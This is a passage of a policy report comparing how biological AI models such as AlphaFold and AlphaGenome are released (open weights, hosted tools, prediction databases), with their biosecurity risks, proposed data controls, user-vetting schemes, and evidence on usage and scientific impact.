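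| Large volume | As much as their hardware can handle | Up to a quota, which people can stretch by pooling accounts | All the published entries, if they can download them in bulk |
| Modification | Yes | Only if the host offers it | No |
| Anonymity | Good, once they have the files | Poor if the host checks identity and keeps records | Good, if they search a downloaded copy |

Open weights meet all four needs, and no other form fully meets more than two. This fits *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), which describes seven levels of access, from a fully closed model to a fully open one, and concludes that the risk of malicious use rises with access. Brammer based some of her judgements on the opinions of a working group because there was little data.

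Neither Solaiman's scale nor Brammer's has a level for a prediction database. Such a database is safer than a hosted tool in that users cannot run new inputs or modify the model, but riskier in the volume and anonymity of use it allows. Which of these differences matters more depends on the field. In biology, Carter and Butchello see the central danger as the design of pathogens, including variants that do not occur in nature. A catalogue of natural proteins has no entries for such variants, so a person seeking to misuse the system would probably most need to run new inputs and modify the model. Because a database allows neither, it adds the least risk of the three forms.

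That conclusion depends on what the developer puts in the database. AlphaGenome Atlas covers billions of mutations that may never have been recorded, and it is acceptable because they are mutations in human DNA. If a developer published the same kind of predictions for a dangerous virus, users would not need the model, and the developer could not recall the files. Developers should therefore assess a database's entries as well as the model that made them.

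Of the three forms, hosted tools vary the most in how much misuse risk they add. A hosted tool can be nearly as safe as a well-chosen database if the operator checks identities strictly, sets low quotas and has staff read the logs. If users can sign up anonymously and nobody monitors them, it gives them most of what open weights do, apart from the ability to modify the model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a release is safe because it is closed.

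### How many biological models have safeguards

AlphaFold went through far more review than most biological models. In Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on who can use the model. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models from the leading companies. Among all other models, 1.4% had safeguards. An earlier count by Villalobos and Atanasov, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, although the most capable ones, including AlphaFold 3, tended to have more.

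These numbers are less worrying than they seem. A model that predicts how well a common enzyme works needs no safeguard, and the same may be true of most biological models. Epoch AI also used language models to extract most of its data from papers, so it would miss precautions the developers did not write down. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards work.

Hosting is also uncommon, with 3.8% of the models available only through an API, while about 23% have open weights. The open-weights figure can understate how many models outsiders could obtain, because 46% of developers share their training data and 28% share their training code. Anyone who has both can retrain the model, which may not cost very much because most biological models are small.

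The number of dangerous models that are open matters more. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out how many there are with a ranking called the Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The team gathered 1,131 tools from the literature, expert suggestions and targeted searches. It found 367 that might be among the most advanced, and from these it chose 57 that covered a wide range of tasks and designs. It then scored each tool on abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was.

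RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as Red, the level of highest concern, and 15 as Amber, which means each needs a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools were open source.

The team picked the 57 tools for their advanced abilities, so the results do not mean that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The scores also took availability into account, so some tools may be in the Red group partly because they are open. Even so, at least eight of the tools that most worried the team were already open to the public. RAND is now building an observatory to keep such ratings up to date, and will share the detailed assessments only with trusted government users.

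### Grading the training data

To identify risky general-purpose models before release, governments have often used the amount of computing power used in training. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin, 2025). But GovAI doubts that computing power is a good guide to risk in biology, and Epoch AI thinks progress there depends more on good data.

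*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments control a small part of biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) details the scheme's five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
| --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
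| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms |

BDL-0 data would stay completely open, and controls would get stricter with each level above it. These would include limits on download speed, records of who used what, and hidden markers that help investigators trace a leak. For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure computing centre and take away only results that someone had checked. The weights of any model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay inside.

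More than 100 researchers have endorsed such controls, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). They would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

BDL-1 explicitly includes model-predicted structures of viral proteins. New additions to the viral collections in the AlphaFold database could therefore fall under the scheme, even though a structure predictor itself may count as very low risk. A prediction database is also training data for the next model, and its developer would have to consider both uses.

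The evidence for the scheme is promising but thin. The protein model ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data, and Evo 2 showed a similar gap. When a group that included some of the people who proposed the scheme fine-tuned Evo 2 on part of the excluded data, it got better at predicting human viruses. This suggests that the data matter, and that anyone with both the open weights and the missing data can close the gap. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that if governments control the data needed for harmful fine-tuning, developers can publish weights with less worry.

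The scheme assumes that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the matching ability. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be wrong, because several models already predict how well viruses thrive from genetic sequences alone. If models can work out dangerous traits from BDL-1 data, guarding data at the higher levels will achieve much less.

Data controls could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, praises the proposal but raises this worry. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. This exemption would help once people have recognised the outbreak, but not in the weeks before, when scientists are still working out what they have found.

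### Openness by default or vetted access

Many of the people who build protein-design tools would rather keep the tools open and apply controls when a design moves from computer to laboratory. In 2024, more than 170 scientists who lead research teams signed community commitments. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, signatories must report worrying research practices and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The institute supports open research and wants suppliers to screen and record all DNA synthesis.

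This has a clear advantage over controlling the models, because a misuser who wants to make something has to get hold of physical material, whichever model they used and whoever released it. But the commitments are voluntary and mainly bind the people least likely to cause harm. Screening is also imperfect. Zakaria describes Microsoft research that found AI-generated sequences could evade the suppliers' screening tools. Upgraded tools now catch some of these sequences, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they will need regular updates as design methods improve.

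Carter and Butchello make the case for vetting users before they reach a risky model. Their framework ties the strictness of the check both to the model's risk and to the form of access:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model? | Who may use it through an API? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
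| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

From level 2 upwards, monitored hosting offsets one level of risk. For level 2, a developer might check an institutional email address. For level 3, it might add a video call or an identity document and look for signs of scientific work. For level 4, it would also check the project's funding or institutional backing. A model moves up the scale if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature or if it works across many kinds of organism.

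Carter and Butchello also argue that hosting can be fairer than open weights, because it reaches researchers who cannot run a model themselves. Vetting users is less fair, particularly to researchers in the Global South, so the framework calls for flexible criteria and free or cheap access. Hosting and vetting would also cost money. Universities develop most biological models, and a laboratory whose students leave every few years will struggle to vet users and run a server for a decade. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, and NTI plans to help build a demonstration platform.

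Google DeepMind has moved some way towards vetted access. In *Our approach to bioresilience*, published with Isomorphic Labs in July 2026, the company said it was giving trusted researchers its latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. For general models such as Gemini, it works out the threats, tests the model against them, adds safeguards and monitors use. It is also trying to adapt SynthID, its method for marking AI-generated content, so that DNA suppliers can recognise AI-designed sequences. This kind of mark suits hosted tools better than open weights, because people who have the weights can remove it.

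The 2021 advisers argued for free and widespread access to AlphaFold. The 2026 policy does not contradict them, because a system that helps design molecules raises concerns that a structure predictor does not. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without suitable safeguards, and that no model had reached that level. DeepMind itself runs the tests behind that judgement, as it did for AlphaFold 3.

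The two approaches differ less than they seem to. CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its own data and AI tools and bases its biosecurity practices on the protein designers' 2024 statement. Both camps would publish a low-risk structure predictor. They disagree about a small number of more worrying tools. Most of the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red are already open source, so vetting could cover only their successors.

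## Who uses each form, and for what

How much is lost by restricting a model depends on how many people would otherwise use it and what they would do with it. DeepMind and others have published many usage figures for the biology models, but they measure very different things.

Usage counts can show whether one release is growing, but they can't be used to rank the three forms because they measure different things. The AlphaFold database doesn't require an account, so its hosts presumably estimate the number of users from web traffic, which may count someone twice if they visit from a laptop and an office computer. The host of a tool that requires registration can count accounts and the jobs or requests each account sends, but a request may come from a student trying the tool or from a script that sends 100,000 overnight. A download count for weights would include copies that nobody ever runs.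 A citation count measures papers, and researchers often cite work that they have read but not used.

| Release | Latest figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold database | Over 3.4 million, March 2026 | Users since 2021 |
| AlphaFold Server | Over 8 million, November 2025 | Predictions since May 2024 |
| AlphaGenome API | About 1 million a day, January 2026 | Requests, from more than 3,000 scientists |
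| AlphaFold 2 in any form | About 28,000, 2025 | Papers that cite it directly for its methods |
| Weights of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGenome | No official figure | Downloads |

### Behind the headline numbers

The AlphaFold database had about 3.3 million users in more than 190 countries by late 2025. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "researchers", which is probably too generous because students and curious visitors can also open the public website. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaFold's impact mentions over 2 million researchers in one place and over 3 million users in another, and one of those numbers may be out of date. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* gives a figure of 3.4 million.

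The count also misses people who see the predictions elsewhere. UniProt, the Protein Data Bank and the genome browser Ensembl have all built them into their own services, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, so a biologist may use an AlphaFold structure in UniProt without visiting the AlphaFold site. The site's total probably understates how many people have used one of its predictions, even though it probably overstates how many scientists rely on the site.

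AlphaFold Server has far fewer users, only "thousands" according to Hassabis and colleagues. These users had made more than 8 million predictions by 25 November 2025. Google had reported the first million in July 2024, about ten weeks after the launch. Both totals average roughly 14,000 predictions a day, so use seems to have stayed flat, even though DeepMind raised the daily quota soon after the launch. Heavy users may have left once they could get the weights or a rebuilt model. About 700 people each running a full quota of 20 jobs every day could have made all these predictions.

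The AlphaGenome API received many more requests from a similarly small group. SiliconANGLE reported that by the time DeepMind published the weights in January 2026, more than 3,000 scientists had adopted the API and it was processing about a million requests a day. That averages more than 300 requests per scientist per day, so scripts must have sent most of them. By September, about 9,000 researchers had used AlphaGenome, according to DeepMind. The API's daily requests were about 70 times the server's daily predictions, but the two counts are a poor guide to relative usefulness because a request may concern a single DNA change, while a server job may model a complex of several molecules.

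DeepMind does not appear to have published download counts for the weights of AlphaFold 2 or AlphaGenome. Such counts would be incomplete anyway, because both licences let users pass on copies. There is also no full count of the models and tools built from these weights. Epoch AI's survey lists seven fine-tuned versions of AlphaFold 2, but they all date from September 2024 or later, and the count excludes tools such as ColabFold that run the original weights.

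Hassabis and colleagues report that more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold and that more than 200,000 have incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The larger figure matches an estimate of 218,000 by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, who also counted indirect links. If paper A cites AlphaFold 2 and paper B cites paper A, they count B as "downstream" of AlphaFold 2. They found nearly 41,000 papers with a direct citation, of which about 28,000 (68%) cited it for its methods. Most of the 200,000 papers are therefore at least one step removed from AlphaFold, and some may have borrowed something quite different from the paper in between.

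### Looking up, running and building

A prediction database is mainly used by people who want to know something about an input it already covers. Crystallographers are a well-documented example. They fire X-rays at a protein crystal and record how the rays scatter, but the recording lacks some of the information needed to determine the structure. They usually solve this by molecular replacement, which means starting from the known structure of a similar protein and adjusting it until it fits the data. Before AlphaFold, this worked only if somebody had already worked out the structure of a similar protein.

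Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined the records that crystallographers file with the Protein Data Bank. Among proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, the share solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points after July 2021, from just under 50%. By early 2024, researchers named an AlphaFold prediction in more than half of the cases where they used this method on a protein without a close solved relative and reported their starting model. Some may have run AlphaFold themselves, but for most catalogued proteins they could download the predicted structure in seconds.

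Hosted tools suit people who have a new input but no hardware to run the model on. Alper and Taner Karagöl, undergraduates in Turkey, taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials during the pandemic and have since published 15 papers. Hassabis and colleagues illustrate the students' story with a redesigned version of EAAT1, a brain-cell protein, in which water-friendly amino acids replace water-repelling ones so that the protein can dissolve. They don't name the tool the students used, but catalogues of natural proteins don't include redesigned ones, so somebody had to run the model on this one. A student without a computing cluster would normally do that through a hosted tool.

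People who build methods need the weights, as the ColabFold team did, and so do people who want to run the model at a scale that a host's quota would not allow. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. It knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. The team used AlphaFold-Multimer, the version for complexes, to screen for proteins that fit together. The screen suggested that Tmem81, a little-known sperm protein, was part of a group of three. Laboratory experiments then supported the idea that this group recognises Bouncer.

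Pauli could not have used the AlphaFold database to answer the question at the time, because it contained only single proteins. In March 2026, EMBL announced that it and its partners had added millions of predicted complexes in response to demand from scientists. Researchers can therefore later look up some predictions that once required the weights, and people who run a model themselves help to show which predictions are worth adding.

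### Did AlphaFold change what scientists do?

Three recent studies try to estimate what scientists would have done without AlphaFold, which usage figures can't show. They compare researchers or proteins that AlphaFold affected more with others it affected less.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work at the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. They compared scientists whose papers built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. They also looked separately at scientists who built on other recent advances in the field. Their data covered about 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They matched researchers with similar careers before AlphaFold 2 and adjusted for other differences between them.

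Scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than the comparison group. Individual researchers also published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more, though the laboratory result was only marginally significant. Other recent advances had similar effects on the number of papers but smaller effects on the number of structures.

The main weakness is that scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite Yu's finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. These biologists might have submitted more structures anyway, because they had better-funded laboratories or were already planning more ambitious projects. Matching scientists on their past careers helps but can't rule this out, as Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge. They also treat a past citation as a sign of continued use, which probably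 exaggerates how much people relied on the model.

Google DeepMind commissioned and supported the study, which the Innovation Growth Lab describes as an independent assessment. The Lab is open about the study's limits, but DeepMind's summary is less careful. Hassabis and colleagues reported an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, whereas the 45% to 49% figure covers all experimental structures. They also reported that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, though they left out that the researchers and laboratories behind such work had no significant increase in clinical citations. The Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

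Hill and Stein compare proteins instead of people, which avoids the problem of who chose to use AlphaFold. Only about 8% of the proteins in Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of UniProt, had an experimental structure before July 2021. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the rest it was often the first good structure. If AlphaFold mattered, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster afterwards.

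Let U₀ and U₁ be the number of papers on unsolved proteins before and after the release, and S₀ and S₁ the number on solved ones. The relative increase is

(U₁ / U₀) / (S₁ / S₀) − 1

Suppose papers on solved proteins rise from 100 to 110 a year, and papers on unsolved ones from 50 to 66. Those are increases of 10% and 32%, so the relative increase for unsolved proteins is 1.32 / 1.10 − 1, or 20%. Comparing growth rates makes sense because the average solved protein started with 9 to 18 times as many papers, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins.

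Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins and estimate that research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. They excluded papers that mainly report a structure, so the estimate covers topics such as what a protein does or how it contributes to disease. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the estimate is relative, so part of the rise could come from scientists moving away from solved proteins, with no increase in total research.

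Citations give weaker evidence than one might expect that AlphaFold increased research on unsolved proteins. By 2024, about 2% of all protein papers cited one of the three main AlphaFold papers. The rate was roughly 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, which is consistent with AlphaFold having an effect. But if AlphaFold caused the whole 35% to 40% increase, and the increase consisted entirely of extra papers, it was responsible for more than a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins. No more than about 3% of the papers on unsolved proteins cited it, so close to nine in ten of the papers it made possible would have to have left out the citation. Some omissions are plausible, since people can see a prediction in UniProt and not think to cite its source, but the gap also leaves room for other causes of the increase.

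Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, and saw no significant difference between solved and unsolved proteins. The estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Licences are unlikely to be the main obstacle, because companies have been free to use the database and AlphaFold 2's weights since early 2022. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Scientists first have to establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, and they may still be doing that for the newly predicted proteins.

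### More experiments, but on familiar proteins

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) studied which proteins scientists chose for new experiments. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence, then compared how experiments on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins changed after the release. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, the number of experimental structures submitted rose by 41%, and the number of follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. The number of first structures did not rise, and a larger share of them were of proteins with close relatives that had already been solved.

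Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A good prediction reduces the value of an experiment that would only reveal a protein's basic shape. It also makes other experiments cheaper, such as those that show how the protein changes shape or how a drug attaches to it, because researchers can start from the predicted structure. The second kind of experiment increased most. These experiments are useful, but their results also become training data for later models, which may then learn more about familiar protein families and less about unusual ones.

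These results seem to contradict those of Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who found that scientists building on AlphaFold 2 solved more unusual structures. The difference may arise because adventurous scientists adopted the model sooner, which would make users' structures look more unusual even if AlphaFold did not lead them to more unusual work. Mohnen and Gans follow the same proteins before and after the release, so their evidence seems stronger. It is not conclusive, because AlphaFold predicts proteins best when they have many known relatives, and research on such proteins might have changed anyway. Mohnen and Gans account for several such differences but cannot account for all of them.

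Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after 2021. This is compatible with the 41% increase that Mohnen and Gans found for fully covered proteins, because they measured a difference between proteins, which can arise when scientists move from one kind to another. Research on function can also spread to less familiar proteins while structural experiments concentrate on familiar ones. A biologist with a reliable prediction may no longer need to solve the structure before studying what the protein does.

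### The database or the code?

None of the three studies separates the effect of the database from that of the code and weights. DeepMind released them a week apart in July 2021, so a simple before-and-after comparison of research cannot separate their effects.

In *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025) tried to use citations to separate the model's users from the database's users. They found that 13,049 papers cited the 2021 paper on the model but not the paper on the database, and 659 did the reverse. The papers that cited only the database paper dealt more with drug discovery and disease mechanisms, and less with machine learning and structure prediction. This fits the idea that people use the database to answer biological questions, while many who want the model are interested in the method itself.

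Romasanta and colleagues then matched each of the 659 papers with one from the other group, by year and by journal or field. The database papers involved an average of 4.9 organisations, compared with 5.6 for the others. This difference was statistically significant, but those in the number of authors and in later citations were not. The database papers may involve fewer organisations because scientists with a database no longer need a partner who can run the model, or because the two groups study different kinds of question.

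Citations are a poor guide to which form people used. The main comparison leaves out the 2,651 papers that cited both works, or 80% of those that cited the database paper. The 659 that cited only the database paper may be unusual. Masaryk University in the Czech Republic produced 45 of them, more than any other institution. Romasanta and colleagues see this as a hint that the database helps institutions outside the usual elite, but a few active groups with the same citation habits could also explain it. Many of the 13,049 papers that cited only the model paper may have used the database, ColabFold or neither.

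One of Hill and Stein's secondary tests comes closer to isolating the database's effect. DeepMind left proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids out of the database, though in principle people could run the public code on them. Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins of 10 to 50 amino acids on either side of that limit. Research on the ones in the database rose by about 14 times relative to the others. But the estimate is extremely imprecise. For 2024 alone, the plausible range is 2 to 200 times. Proteins this short also make up less than 2% of the data and aren't typical, so the test supports some effect but gives little idea of its size.

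The database grew in stages, which allows a better test, not used in any of these studies, of whether researchers relied on the database or ran the model themselves. DeepMind added about 365,000 structures in July 2021, another 560,000 in December and most of the remaining 200 million in July 2022. The code was public throughout. If research on a protein increased only after its structure entered the database, the database probably caused the increase. If research increased at the same time on proteins still missing from the database, people were probably running the model themselves. Researchers would have to account for DeepMind adding the most biologically important proteins first, and they would need publication dates by month instead of by year.

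### Free is not the same as accessible

More than a million of the database's users live in low- and middle-income countries, according to Hassabis and colleagues. That is about three in ten users. The number is impressive for a specialised scientific resource, but more than 80% of the world's people live in those countries, so use per person is only around a tenth of the rate in rich ones. The category also includes China and India, which have large research systems. The total doesn't show how many users are in countries like Malawi or Bolivia, where a free database might make the most difference. DeepMind does not appear to have published a similar breakdown for its hosted tools or weights.

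Solaiman and colleagues distinguish making a model available from making it accessible, and they divide accessibility into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and money, technical usability covers the skills and software a user needs, and utility covers whether the system does what the user wants, for example in a language they understand.

A cheap laptop and an internet connection are enough to use the AlphaFold database, whereas running AlphaFold 2 locally takes much more hardware. Hosted tools avoid that hardware requirement, but some still take programming skill. People who can't code can use AlphaFold Server, but the AlphaGenome API required some programming, which shut out many clinicians and laboratory biologists until the Atlas provided a website.

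Even with a simple website, users need to know how to interpret a prediction. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 predicted and experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in one default shape, though the protein may change shape when it binds a drug or another molecule. Newcomers may not know to check for these problems, as experienced structural biologists do.

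EMBL-EBI runs a free online course on these points. Its webinar series *AlphaFold in practice*, in October and November 2026, also takes researchers through real projects, including one on bacteria that resist the antibiotic gentamicin. Anyone can watch the recordings. This is a sensible use of money, because training researchers costs far less than building another model and may help more people use the existing ones. The Karagöls' story suggests that motivated students can go far with good tutorials, but two very successful students are not evidence that most people would do as well.

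Terms of use are another barrier, especially for small firms in poorer countries. A start-up in Nairobi can build a product on the AlphaFold database for free, but it may not use AlphaFold Server for that work, and it needs a commercial arrangement to use what it finds in AlphaGenome Atlas. Google applies the same rules to multinational drug companies, but they can afford to buy a licence or train their own model. Exempting small companies in low-income countries would cost Google little revenue and make its claims about worldwide access more accurate.

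People also need a laboratory to act on most predictions. Solving one structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, and testing a possible drug target takes cells, chemicals and trained staff. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's review of earlier research found that the benefits of AI in science still depend heavily on existing resources and connections. A free database may therefore help almost everyone a little, but it may help well-equipped laboratories much more.

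Developers can lower several of these barriers without releasing anything new. They can pay for training, offer free computing to laboratories that lack it and relax commercial terms for small firms. Solaiman and colleagues caution that the same measures can help malicious users, who also benefit from simple interfaces and free computing credits. That is a weak reason to withhold such help for AlphaFold, because DeepMind's advisers saw little added risk. But if a model could help someone design a pathogen, making it easier to use could add as much risk as releasing it.
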